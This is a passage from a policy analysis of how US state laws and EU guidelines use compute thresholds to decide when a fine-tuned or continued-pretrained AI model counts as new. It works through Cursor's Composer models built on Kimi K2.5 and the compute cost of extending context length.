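California's legislature had considered a more precise test in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm, and legislators had to decide who was responsible for a model that someone else had modified.

Under one draft of SB 1047, a model stopped being a derivative of the original once someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25% of the original's training compute. Below that level, the original developer remained responsible. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, welcomed the change in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*. He argued that without it, a company that released open weights could have been liable for unrelated models that others later trained on top of them. He wanted the drafters to make clear that "fine-tuning" included further pretraining. The draft also required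 developers to give modifiers enough information to work out whether they had passed 25%. SB 53 has no such duty, which is partly why a rule on inherited compute would be hard to apply.

A later draft set a fixed compute threshold for when fine-tuning created a new model. *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the version proposed for its June 2024 hearing. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, using compute that cost more than $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned one of these with at least 3 × 10^25 operations became the developer of a new covered model. Fine-tuning with fewer operations produced a "covered model derivative", and the original developer had to take reasonable precautions against harm from it. This draft defined fine-tuning as adjusting a trained model's weights by exposing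 it to additional data, which clearly includes continued pretraining.

The two tests set the same threshold when the base model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train, because a quarter of that is 3 × 10^25. The gap between them widens as models grow. The table shows how much training an outsider would have to add before becoming responsible for the result. It includes SB 53 under both readings for comparison. A dash means the base model was too small for SB 1047 to cover.

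| Base model (operations) | SB 1047, 25% draft | SB 1047, fixed draft | SB 53, inherited compute | SB 53, own compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^25 | – | – | More than 8 × 10^25 | More than 10^26 |
| 9 × 10^25 | – | – | More than 10^25 | More than 10^26 |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | More than 3 × 10^25 | At least 3 × 10^25 | Any amount | More than 10^26 |
| 10^27 | More than 2.5 × 10^26 | At least 3 × 10^25 | Any amount | More than 10^26 |

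Under the relative test, someone could add 2 × 10^26 operations to the largest base model, twice the compute SB 1047 required for a covered model, and the original developer would still be responsible. The fixed test would make the modifier responsible after 3 × 10^25 operations, only 3% of the base model's compute. The fixed test makes sense if that much compute can teach any model dangerous skills, but less sense if it barely changes a very large model.

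These tests would have the opposite problem if a legislature applied them to small base models. For the K2 flagship, the 25% threshold would be 6 × 10^23 operations, which a well-funded company could reach. Under the fixed test, a modifier could add more than twelve times the flagship's original training compute and the result would still count as a derivative. SB 1047 avoided this by covering only large models. The European Commission's one-third criterion is relative, like the 25% draft, but it applies to much smaller models.

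A fixed compute threshold is practical because someone modifying a model needs to know only that the bill covers the base model, not how much compute it took to train. But a fixed threshold goes out of date as training runs grow, so the June version let a new state agency reset both compute thresholds from 2027.

SB 53 kept the 10^26 threshold but dropped the tests for derivatives. It mainly requires developers to publish information, so there was less need to divide responsibility for harm between two companies.

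### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally defined a frontier model using thresholds for both compute and cost. The final version adopts California's definition instead, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). The law firm Davis Polk reads the compute threshold as counting both the original training run and later training or fine-tuning of a preceding foundation model.

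New York's rules on updates also match California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists requirements for a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model and for a framework that explains when a model has been modified enough to need a report.

New York's law leaves the same doubt about inherited compute. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) advises that companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers. This should reassure a company that sends requests to someone else's model. It doesn't settle whether a company that changes the weights is a frontier developer, because that goes beyond building an application.

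New York may be the first of the three states to issue binding rules on these points. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). If that power extends to the law's definitions, the office could specify what makes a modification substantial, or when someone who modifies a model counts as a frontier developer.

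Illinois came closest to addressing, in the statute itself, people who modify another company's model. On 19 May 2026 Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which had two sentences on the subject. The first provided that a company that trained a frontier model was not the frontier developer of a version modified by an unaffiliated person. The second made that person a frontier developer if they met the definition's requirements for the modified version.

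The first sentence would have answered the question Out of Control raises about the original developer. The second would not have fully settled whether a modifier meets the requirements, because that still depends on whether inherited compute counts.

Two days later Edly-Allen filed another *Amendment to Senate Bill 315*, which deleted both sentences without giving a reason, so the deletion is weak evidence of what the legislature wanted. Someone arguing for a duty on original developers could point out that lawmakers considered an exemption and removed it. An original developer could answer that the exemption was unnecessary, since it does not deploy someone else's version.

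Illinois enacted SB 315 as *Public Act 104-0538*, which defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" for one. The definition omits the words "the person has used", which best support the own-compute reading in California. An Illinois court could still reach the same result, because the definition is about the compute used in that person's training, but it would have less text to rely on.

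Otherwise Illinois follows California on updates, and the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* that the statute doesn't define "substantial". One difference is that the version the Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 to check compliance with the rules on frameworks and reports. The auditor can see the documents needed for this check, and so could examine a decision that an update was not substantial. Outsiders in California would find that hard to do.

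A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would not require a developer to publish a new safety protocol or report if it did not reasonably foresee any "material difference" in capabilities or risks between the model and one it had already evaluated. Because this test is based on what a model can do, it could cover a short but consequential round of training that a compute ratio would miss. But it relies on what the developer expects before properly testing the new version, when an unexpected ability would be easiest to overlook.

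### What California's Department of Technology can settle

An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general change by regulation which developers the law covers. The final bill replaced that power with annual recommendations from the Department of Technology, according to the same Assembly committee's later analysis, *SB 53* (2025). The Department can only recommend changes to the legislature, though Curl describes it as able to update the definition itself.

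The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The state's register lists none as filed (California Agency Reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*). The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page repeats the statutory definitions without interpreting them. The Department accepted public comments until the end of May 2026.

In its review, the Department must consider whether people can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the definitions are to apply, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The first two criteria favour counting only a company's own compute, because a company can plan its own training budget but may never learn how much compute the base model took. Outside verification is difficult either way, but it is probably harder if the base model's compute also counts and the base model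 is near the threshold, since a regulator would need reliable figures from two companies.

The Department's review covers only the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It could recommend a clear rule on inherited compute, but the statute doesn't require it to consider what "substantially modified" means. The meaning of that term will depend on developers' frameworks unless the legislature acts or the attorney general takes a case to court.

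## How much training does a continued-pretraining offshoot add to its base model?

European and US rules on changed models depend heavily on compute, so it matters how much compute developers add in practice. An offshoot is a model made by continuing the pretraining of an existing base model, often to make it better at one subject such as programming. Some developers add a few per cent of the base model's compute and others add several times as much. Cursor's Composer 2 is at the high end. Moonshot AI made Composer 2's base model, Kimi K2.5, by continuing the pretraining of Kimi K2 (unrelated to the K2 Team's K2-Horizon).

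### How continued pretraining works

The developer continues training the base model's weights on different text. Cursor used mostly code. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the mix also included web text, and that the model learned about code libraries, common patterns in code and the world in general.

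The main danger is forgetting. A network stores its old skills in the same weights that the new training changes, so learning one thing can damage another. With a mixed data set, training reduces a weighted average of two errors:

error = w × (error on code) + (1 − w) × (error on other text)

Here w is the share of code in the training mix. If w is 1, the model can get much worse at French or medicine without any penalty, as long as its code improves. Keeping some general text in the mix restores the penalty but leaves fewer tokens for code.

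A higher learning rate lets the model learn new material faster but overwrites more of what it learned before. This is one reason developers usually continue at a rate well below the peak of the original run, as the K2 Team did in its mid-training. At a lower rate, though, the developer may need many more tokens to get the same improvement.

Cursor was willing to lose some of its model's general ability. Cassano compares a model to a storage drive with a limited number of bits, and says Cursor wants to use all of them for software engineering inside its own product. He argues that the company has to "free up the weights from distractions" to take in more coding data. His interviewer, Sonya Huang, objected that large general models had overtaken the small specialised coding models of a few years ago. Cassano answered that the large laboratories also train on a lot of code, so their models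 are partly specialised too.

It is hard to tell how much Composer 2 forgot, because Cursor compares it with Kimi K2.5 only on coding benchmarks. One visible difference is that K2.5 accepts images and video, while *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, in the newsletter The Batch, lists text as the only input for the later Composer 2.5. This doesn't prove that the model lost the ability to process images and video, because Cursor may have left that feature out of its product.

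Continued pretraining can also make a model more general. Moonshot's Kimi team trained K2.5 on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images on top of K2, and reports that at that scale vision and language improved together, with neither improving at the other's expense. The team also reports that K2.5 outperformed K2 on every type of task in its internal coding benchmark. These are the developer's findings about its own product, but they fit the idea that training for longer on a broad mix of data limits forgetting. A compute ratio would not distinguish this kind of change from Cursor's specialisation.

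### Why developers build on an existing model

Cassano's main reason for starting from an open model was time. Otherwise, Cursor would have needed to learn pretraining, then mid-training, then reinforcement learning before it had anything to offer users. With an open model, it could release something useful quickly and work backwards through those stages.

If the base accounts for a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2, training an equally good base from scratch would have increased Cursor's compute use by only a third. Cursor also avoided running failed experiments and collecting trillions of tokens of general data, which this comparison leaves out.

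A developer choosing a base model wants one that will respond well to further training, which may not be the one that already performs best. Cursor's researchers considered GLM-5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives GLM-5 higher scores than K2.5 on all three coding benchmarks, including 59.6 to 47.3 on Terminal-Bench, which tests work in a computer's command line. The researchers still chose K2.5, based on how well each candidate predicted Cursor's own code, what it knew about programming, how well it kept track of a file through many edits, and how efficiently it would run. They tested programming knowledge with questions drawn from cases where earlier Composer models had to read a library's source code or search the web.

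VentureBeat suggests that Cursor also chose Kimi because OpenAI's open-weight models forget easily under heavy reinforcement learning. It cites only those models' reputation among developers, and they are not among the three models that Cursor's researchers name.

The main drawback of continuing from a base model is that the developer mostly has to keep its architecture. K2.5 and Composer 2 both have 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Cursor did add some layers that predict several tokens ahead, which mainly make the model faster. It trained these layers from scratch to imitate the main model's predictions.

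Cursor's researchers think Composer 2 is probably smaller than rival companies' models of similar ability. A developer normally has to train from scratch to get a much larger model. Cursor announced in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that it was training a significantly larger model this way with SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, using ten times more total compute.

### From Kimi K2 to Composer 2.5

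Moonshot began K2.5 from Kimi-K2-Base, according to *Kimi-K2.5*, NVIDIA's description of the model for developers. The name "Kimi-K2-Base" suggests that this was the K2 checkpoint before post-training, not the finished K2 assistant.

Cursor released Composer 2 in March 2026 without naming its base model. Within hours, a developer called Fynn intercepted the product's network traffic and found a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5-rl", VentureBeat reported. Fynn concluded that Composer 2 was "just Kimi K2.5 with RL". That description left out the continued pretraining, which the identifier does not indicate.

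Lee Robinson confirmed the connection and gave his one-quarter figure in reply. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, admitted that Cursor should have disclosed it from the start. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot congratulated Cursor on its "continued pretraining & high-compute RL training" and said that Cursor used K2.5 through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under an authorised commercial partnership. Being an authorised customer is different from training a model on Moonshot's behalf, so Cursor still looks like a downstream modifier under the European guidelines.

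When Cursor launched Composer 2.5, it named the base model and gave a more precise figure for its own share of the compute. According to the product page, *介绍 Composer 2.5*, additional training and reinforcement learning account for 85%. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* describes an accompanying chart that splits the rest between Kimi K2 and K2.5, at 7.5% each.

Based on the chart, if K2 and K2.5 used equal compute and have the same number of active parameters, Moonshot trained K2 on about 15 trillion tokens too, and K2.5's added-compute ratio was about 1. Composer 2.5's base share is 15%, so its ratio is 85 ÷ 15, or about 5.7.

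The table compares these cases with the mid-training of two open models. The European one-third criterion would apply only to the two models in the table that Cursor made, because Cursor did not develop their base models.

| Further training | Base tokens | Added tokens | Added-compute ratio | Above one third? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B, mid-training and context extension | 5.5 trillion | 0.3 trillion | 0.055 | No |
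| K2-Horizon flagship, mid-training | 15.1 trillion | 1.9 trillion | 0.13 | No |
| Kimi K2.5, from Kimi K2 | About 15 trillion (inferred) | About 15 trillion | About 1 | Yes |
| Composer 2, from Kimi K2.5 | About 30 trillion (inferred) | Undisclosed | About 3 | Yes |
| Composer 2.5, from Kimi K2.5 | About 30 trillion (inferred) | Undisclosed | About 5.7 | Yes |

The ratio also depends on what counts as the base. Suppose an outsider trains Kimi K2.5 on another 8 trillion tokens. The ratio is 0.27, below the European threshold, if the base includes all training since the start of K2. It is 0.53, above the threshold, if the base includes only the K2.5 stage. The Commission would probably use the larger base, because it treats Moonshot's work on K2 and K2.5 as one lifecycle.

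Cursor seems to have gone back to Kimi K2.5 and redone the continued pretraining for Composer 2.5, rather than building on Composer 2. It says that both models started from the same Kimi checkpoint, and it changed the optimiser, the algorithm that turns errors into weight changes, from AdamW for Composer 2 to Muon for Composer 2.5's continued pretraining. Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6 by the time Composer 2.5 came out. Build Fast with AI (2026) calls the decision to stay with K2.5 a deliberate bet on more reinforcement learning, but Cursor may have started before K2.6 was available.

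### How much of the added compute was pretraining?

Most of what Cursor added was probably reinforcement learning. Cassano describes the mid-training, which Cursor's researchers call continued pretraining, as almost at the scale of pretraining. If that means about 15 trillion tokens, this stage alone had a ratio of 0.5. The total ratio of 3 is equivalent to ordinary training on about 90 trillion tokens, so continued pretraining would be about a sixth of what Cursor added. It would be more than half only if Cursor had used more than 45 trillion tokens for this stage, one and a half times as many as Moonshot used for K2 and K2.5 together.

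On these figures, the continued pretraining alone would pass one third of the base compute at 10 trillion tokens. Cassano's "almost" could mean a number above or below that. Composer 2 is well above the threshold when reinforcement learning is included, but its continued pretraining alone may not have passed it.

The European guidelines may not count the compute used to generate attempts during reinforcement learning. Estimates from Cassano and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks show how much this matters for Composer 2. Generating a token takes about a third of the compute of training on it, so in theory generation should need about a third as many chips as training. Dzhulgakov said the conventional split is much less efficient, with two thirds of the chips generating attempts and one third training.

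In the least favourable case, all of Cursor's added compute went into reinforcement learning and the compute spent on generation does not count. With the efficient split, three quarters of the compute then counts, and the ratio falls from 3 to 2.25. With the conventional split, a third counts, and the ratio falls to 1. Both ratios are still far above one third.

### Does Composer 2 pass 10^25 FLOP?

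The published figures allow a rough estimate using the formula 6 × parameters × tokens. It rests on these assumptions:

- Kimi K2 and K2.5 both have 32 billion active parameters.
- Moonshot trained each stage on about 15 trillion tokens, and image tokens took as much compute as text.
- Moonshot's own reinforcement learning and private synthetic data are small enough to ignore.
- Robinson's quarter refers to K2 and K2.5 together, as in the later chart.

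The results are:

- Kimi K2: 6 × 32 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 2.88 × 10^24 FLOP
- Kimi K2.5, including K2: 2 × 2.88 × 10^24 ≈ 5.76 × 10^24 FLOP
- Composer 2: 5.76 × 10^24 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP
- Composer 2.5: 5.76 × 10^24 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Composer 2 therefore probably exceeds the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP by a factor of about two. The most doubtful assumption is what Robinson meant by the base. If he meant only the K2.5 stage, Cursor added three times 2.88 × 10^24 FLOP, and the cumulative total is 1.4 × 10^25, still above the threshold. If only a third of Cursor's compute also counted, the total would fall below the threshold, to about 8.6 × 10^24. That combination is unlikely because the Commission counts compute more broadly for systemic risk.

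Cursor's hardware provides an independent check on the estimate. Cursor would have had to add about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which would take about 34 days on 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 30% of peak speed. Cassano says that Cursor has tens of thousands of chips, and it trained the model on Nvidia's newer B300s, so it had more than enough computing power to do this.

Kimi K2.5 itself seems to stay below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Moonshot's reinforcement learning and other uncounted work would have to use almost three quarters as much compute as pretraining to push it over. If they did, Composer 2 would still be in the systemic-risk class because of its base model. If K2.5 is below the threshold, Cursor has heavier duties than Moonshot, provided that Cursor offers Composer in the EU.

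On this estimate, Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 are both below California's threshold of 10^26, even with all the inherited compute included, so the dispute over who inherits compute does not change the result. Cursor's larger model might exceed the threshold, since ten times the estimate for Composer 2.5 is about 3.8 × 10^26. Cursor and SpaceXAI would be training that model from scratch.

### What the added training changed

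Cursor has published scores, all percentages, for the base and both offshoots. CursorBench consists of tasks from Cursor engineers' coding sessions, and SWE-bench Multilingual tests whether a model can fix reported problems in open-source software. The Kimi K2.5 scores come from runs in Cursor's own harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions.

| | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
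|---|---|---|---|
| Added-compute ratio over K2.5 | 0 | 3 | 5.7 |
| CursorBench 3 | 36.0 | 61.3 | – |
| CursorBench 3.1 | – | 52.2 | 63.2 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 | 69.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.7 | 79.8 |

Composer 2 scored 25.3 points higher than its base on CursorBench, 14.4 higher on Terminal-Bench and 8.6 higher on SWE-bench Multilingual. All three gains come from the same added compute, so the ratio of 3 is little help in predicting how much a particular ability will improve. The largest gain is on the benchmark closest to the data and tools Cursor trained with.

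Part of the gain also comes from the harness. Cursor trained Composer 2 in its own harness, which was new to K2.5. In Moonshot's harness, K2.5 scored 73.0 on SWE-bench Multilingual, 7.9 points higher than in Cursor's and almost level with Composer 2. Moonshot reports 50.8 for K2.5 on Terminal-Bench, so most of Composer 2's lead there remains. K2.5 has no CursorBench score from outside Cursor, but some of the 25-point gain there probably comes from Composer 2's training with Cursor's tools.

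This familiarity helps customers, who use the model in the same harness. But it is weaker evidence that the model can do things its base could not, which is what a regulator assessing risk would want to know.

The Batch reports that Composer 2.5 came third on an independent coding index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, scoring 63 against the leader's 67. This confirms that the model is strong, but the comparison doesn't include K2.5, so it can't show how much Cursor's training improved on K2.5.

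The scores also reflect both continued pretraining and reinforcement learning. Cursor gives no score for a version of Composer 2 trained without one of these stages, so the table cannot show how much each contributed.

### Does more compute reliably mean more change?

Cursor's researchers tested the link between the two stages on a smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, which has about 30 billion parameters. They continued its pretraining at three levels of compute, each a fixed multiple of the one before. They then gave all three versions the same short fine-tuning and reinforcement learning run.

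The versions that predicted code better after fine-tuning earned higher rewards after the same number of reinforcement learning steps. More compute generally lowers prediction error, so this links compute to ability. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush concludes that better base knowledge reliably leads to a better agent.

"Reliably" is a strong word for an experiment with three points on one model. The researchers label the amounts of training only by size, so readers cannot convert them into added-compute ratios or tell what happened around one third. They measured reward only on coding tasks, so the effect on the model's other abilities is unclear. The experiment supports the claim that more continued pretraining of the right kind helps reinforcement learning, but it does not show that a given ratio produces a given change.

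Cursor used about 1.9 times as much added compute for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2, and the score rose by 7.6 points on Terminal-Bench and 6.1 on SWE-bench Multilingual. The first block of added compute, three times the base model's compute, had raised those scores by 14.4 and 8.6 points, so the gain per unit of compute was smaller the second time.

| Benchmark | Points per base-sized block of compute, K2.5 to Composer 2 | Points per base-sized block, Composer 2 to Composer 2.5 |
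|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 2.9 | 2.3 |

Diminishing returns would explain this pattern, but Cursor also changed its methods. It trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks, such as rebuilding a feature deleted from a program, and on written hints about specific mistakes. Two models trained with equal compute on different tasks could differ a lot, so some of the improvement comes from the methods rather than the amount of training.

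Compute is also a poor guide to how much the weights change. During reinforcement learning, Cursor had to send new weights to data centres around the world every few minutes. The full model takes up about a terabyte, but the changes from one training step to the next compress to a few gigabytes because each step alters the weights only slightly. Dzhulgakov puts the saving at around twenty times. Reinforcement learning uses a lot of computation for each small adjustment, since the model may work through hundreds of steps before it earns a single reward. A FLOP of reinforcement learning therefore changes a model very differently from a FLOP of pretraining, although the compute ratio counts them equally. This doesn't show that Composer 2 stayed close to K2.5, because small changes can add up over a long run and can greatly affect behaviour.

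Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or only makes a model use the ones it has. Some argue that it mainly makes the model more likely to find solutions that the base model could already produce. Cursor's researchers disagree, because both the average score and the best score out of several attempts at the same task rose during training. They argue that the best score would have stayed flat if the model were only becoming more consistent.

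But a rising best-of-several score is compatible with both views unless the number of attempts is very large. Suppose a model solves a task 1% of the time. The chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^8, or about 8%. If training raises the success rate to 5%, that chance becomes about 34%, even though the model could already produce the solution. Cassano himself offers a theory closer to the sceptics' for the early part of training, in which reinforcement learning mostly gets the model to act like an expert and not like a student. He thinks later gains take much more compute and come with new patterns of reasoning.

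This affects whether an offshoot is new in any useful sense. If most of Composer 2's skill was latent in K2.5, a thorough enough search for hidden abilities during K2.5's safety assessment might have found it. If the later training created the skill, no test of K2.5 could have found it.

Cursor's continued pretraining gives another reason to doubt that one third is a natural dividing line. The company's researchers tracked how well the model predicted Cursor's own code and found that the error fell log-linearly during the run. If that means each doubling of the added tokens brings an equal improvement, most of the change comes early. Going from 1% of the base model's compute to 33% takes about five doublings, while going from 33% to 300% takes only about three. On that measure, a modifier who stopped just short of the European threshold would already have more than half of the improvement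 between 1% and 300%.

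## What does it cost to lengthen a model's context, and is the result a new model?

Developers often want a model to read longer inputs than it saw in pretraining, such as a whole code repository or the full record of an agent's work. Extending the context usually adds far less compute than Cursor added to Kimi K2.5. The amount is easy to underestimate, though, because each token takes more compute to train on in a long sequence than in a short one. The extended model may also manage tasks that the earlier version could not attempt, so a small compute ratio is not enough to determine whether it is a new model.

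### Why a model fails beyond its trained length

A model's attention layers compare each token with others in the text to find the relevant ones, and the comparison has to account for how far apart the tokens are. Most open models do this with rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which split the vectors that represent a token in the comparison into pairs of numbers and rotate each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Under the formal definition in *PoSE* (2023), the result of a comparison depends on the distance between two tokens, not on their positions in the text.

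The pairs rotate at different speeds, and a constant called the base sets how slow the slowest ones are. With a base of 10,000, a common early choice, the fastest pair turns by one radian per token and the slowest takes roughly 50,000 tokens to make a full turn. If no training sequence is longer than 8,192 tokens, the slowest pairs never get further than about a sixth of a turn. A 30,000-token input takes them to angles that never came up in training, so the weights have not been trained to use them. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) found that unfamiliar position signals beyond the trained window tend to make the attention pattern collapse.

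The simplest remedy is to squeeze the positions of a long input into the range the model knows. If L is the old limit and L′ the new one, the model treats the token at position m as if it were at

m × L ÷ L′

When positional interpolation extends a model's context from 8,192 to 32,768 tokens, the token at position 20,000 gets the angles of position 5,000. *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Positional Interpolation* (2023) used this method to extend LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters from 2,048 to 32,768 tokens. The models kept their quality relatively well on tasks that fitted the original window.

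Squeezing leaves neighbouring tokens only a quarter of a step apart, which makes it harder for the model to tell their order. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes two ways to limit this. NTK-aware scaling raises the base, which slows the slow pairs a lot and the fast pairs very little, so nearby tokens stay distinct. *YaRN* (2023) combines that with a correction to how sharply attention concentrates. In *ChatQA 2* (2024), researchers raised Llama 3's base from 500,000 to 150 million to reach 128K tokens.

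None of this changes the weights. A user can rescale an open model by editing a line or two in its configuration file, and the model will then behave differently. In the literal sense of "new", which compares weights, it is still the same model.

### Why some training usually follows

Rescaling without further training can look better than it is. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) reports that models extended with YaRN and similar methods still predict the next token well in long texts, but do much worse on tasks where the important information lies deep in the input, beyond the trained length. On those tasks, they can perform about as well as if the input had been cut to the trained length. Average prediction error barely reflects this, because a model can usually guess the next word from the last few thousand words.

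DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, rescaled the position encoding of *DeepSeek-Coder* (2024) by a factor of four, which in theory let the model process 64K tokens. It then trained the model for 1,000 steps on batches of 512 sequences of 16K tokens each, about 8.4 billion tokens in all. The model's answers were most reliable within 16K tokens, the length used in this training.

A few billion tokens can be enough when the training sequences are as long as the target. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* suggests 1 to 5 billion tokens of long documents. *AdaRoPE* (2026) used less data to extend SmolLM-2-1.7B and Llama-3-8B from 8K to 64K tokens. It froze the weights and tuned only the position settings, with as few as 100 samples, and got much better results on long inputs than YaRN did. With more training, its best recipe tuned the position settings alone and then trained them together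 with a small set of additional weights.

According to *Short Data, Long Context* (2026), models that continue pretraining on longer sequences also often lose some of their skill on short ones. Meta planned for this when it trained the 405-billion-parameter model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It raised the context length from 8K to 128K tokens in six stages, and ended each stage only when the model's scores on short inputs had fully recovered and it could find a planted sentence anywhere in an input of the new length without a mistake.

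### What a long token costs

The rule of six operations per parameter per token leaves out the comparisons between tokens, whose number grows with the length of the sequence. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives the missing term. For full attention, the cost of one training token is about

6N + 12 × L × d × T

where N is the number of parameters, L the number of layers, d the width (how many numbers represent each token inside the network) and T the sequence length. In every layer the network multiplies a token's vector by those of all T tokens to score them, then uses the scores to collect information from all T tokens. Each of these two steps takes 2 × d × T operations in the forward pass and three times that once the backward pass is included, which gives the 12.

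For a model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and a width of 8,192, the parameter term is 4.2 × 10^11 operations per token at every context length. The length term is 6.4 × 10^10 at 8,192 tokens, which adds about 15%. At 131,072 tokens it is 1.03 × 10^12, about 2.5 times the parameter term, so each token takes around three times as many operations as at 8,192.

A language model doesn't need all of these comparisons, because it predicts each token from the ones before it and causal masking hides the later ones. The first token attends only to itself and the last attends to the whole sequence, so the average token attends to about half of it. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the rule of six, uses a length term half as large as the one above.

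| Sequence length | Length term ÷ parameter term, all pairs | With causal masking |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 32,768 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| 131,072 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 10 |

The saving depends on the software skipping the hidden half, and there is evidence that good software does. When Cursor's engineers trained Composer 2, they split long sequences between chips. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* explains that the chips with the later tokens would have had more work, so the engineers gave each chip one early piece and one late piece of the sequence. If the chips had been calculating every pair, the work would already have been even.

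Sparse attention also skips most of the visible pairs. In one common design, every fourth layer uses full attention and the others attend only to the last 4K tokens. For the 70-billion-parameter model at 131,072 tokens, this would cut the length term from 1.2 times the parameter term to about 0.36 times. Without sparse attention or something similar, training on million-token sequences would take roughly ten times the compute per token that the rule of six gives.

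In mixture-of-experts models, the length term becomes significant at shorter contexts. Only the active parameters count towards N, but every token still goes through attention in every layer. A model with few active parameters for its width and depth therefore uses a larger share of its compute to compare tokens.

### When the Commission's shortcut goes wrong

The European Commission accepts the 6 × P × D shortcut for some large models. In the 70-billion-parameter example, however, the length term alone reaches the Commission's 30% margin at about 16,000 tokens if the chips calculate every pair of tokens, or at about 32,000 with causal masking. Plenty of long-context training uses much longer sequences.

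The Commission's guidelines include a condition meant to catch this, but it seems to contain a mistake. A footnote treats the compute added by context as negligible when the number of parameters is much larger than one twelfth of the number of input tokens. Kaplan and colleagues, whom the Commission cites for the formula, compare that twelfth with the model's width instead. One twelfth of 131,072 tokens is about 10,900, which is more than the example's width of 8,192 but a tiny fraction of its 70 billion parameters. The footnote would therefore treat the context compute as negligible, although it is larger than all the other compute combined. A model with a billion parameters would pass the footnote's test at any context length in use today.

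The mistake has a limited effect on a model's total compute because developers save long sequences for the end of training. Meta gave the extra compute they need as its reason for not training on them earlier. Suppose a developer trains the example model on 15 trillion tokens in sequences of 8,192, then on 800 billion in sequences of 131,072. The shortcut gives 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the true figure is about 13% higher with causal masking or 27% higher without it. Both differences are within the Commission's margin.

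The added-compute ratio is much more sensitive. In this example it is 0.05 by token count, but 0.11 by operations with masking and 0.16 without. An outsider relying on token counts would expect training to reach the one-third criterion after 5 trillion tokens at the longer length. By operations, training would reach it after about 2.4 trillion tokens with masking and 1.7 trillion without.

The ratio of 0.13 for K2-Horizon's mid-training also counts all tokens alike. The K2 Team raised the context to 512k during that stage, so the true ratio is probably higher.

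A developer can avoid the error by adding the length term or by estimating compute from chip time, which includes the time spent on attention. A ratio based on chip time is accurate only if utilisation was similar in both stages, and long sequences may run less efficiently.

### How much developers have added

The ratios in the table vary widely. Those for Llama 3 and *ChatQA 2* assume a base of 15 trillion tokens, close to DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion. All the ratios compare token counts, so they understate the relative compute needed to lengthen the context.

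| Case | Sequence length | Added tokens | Token ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 8K to 128K | About 800 billion | About 0.05 |
| *ChatQA 2*, from Llama 3 | 8K to 128K | 8 billion | About 0.0005 |
| Qwen3 | 4K to 32K | Hundreds of billions | Roughly 0.01–0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | To 128K | About 126 billion | 0.009 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | To 128K, as before | 839 billion | 0.057 |

Llama 3 and *ChatQA 2* make the most useful comparison. Meta and an outside team both extended Llama 3 models from 8K to 128K tokens, but Meta trained on 800 billion tokens, a hundred times as many as the other team. One can therefore infer very little about the amount of training from the length of the extension, or the reverse. Meta may have used most of its tokens to make the model reliable at long lengths and to restore its scores on short inputs, neither of which changes the advertised context length.

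Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on more than 35 trillion tokens in sequences of 4,096 tokens before moving to sequences of 32,768, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Three quarters of the text in the last stage came in pieces of 16K to 32K tokens. Long documents are scarce, which can limit an extension as much as compute does. In *SpectralShift* (2026), researchers planned an extension to 128K but worked mostly at 64K because their dataset had too few texts beyond 128K.

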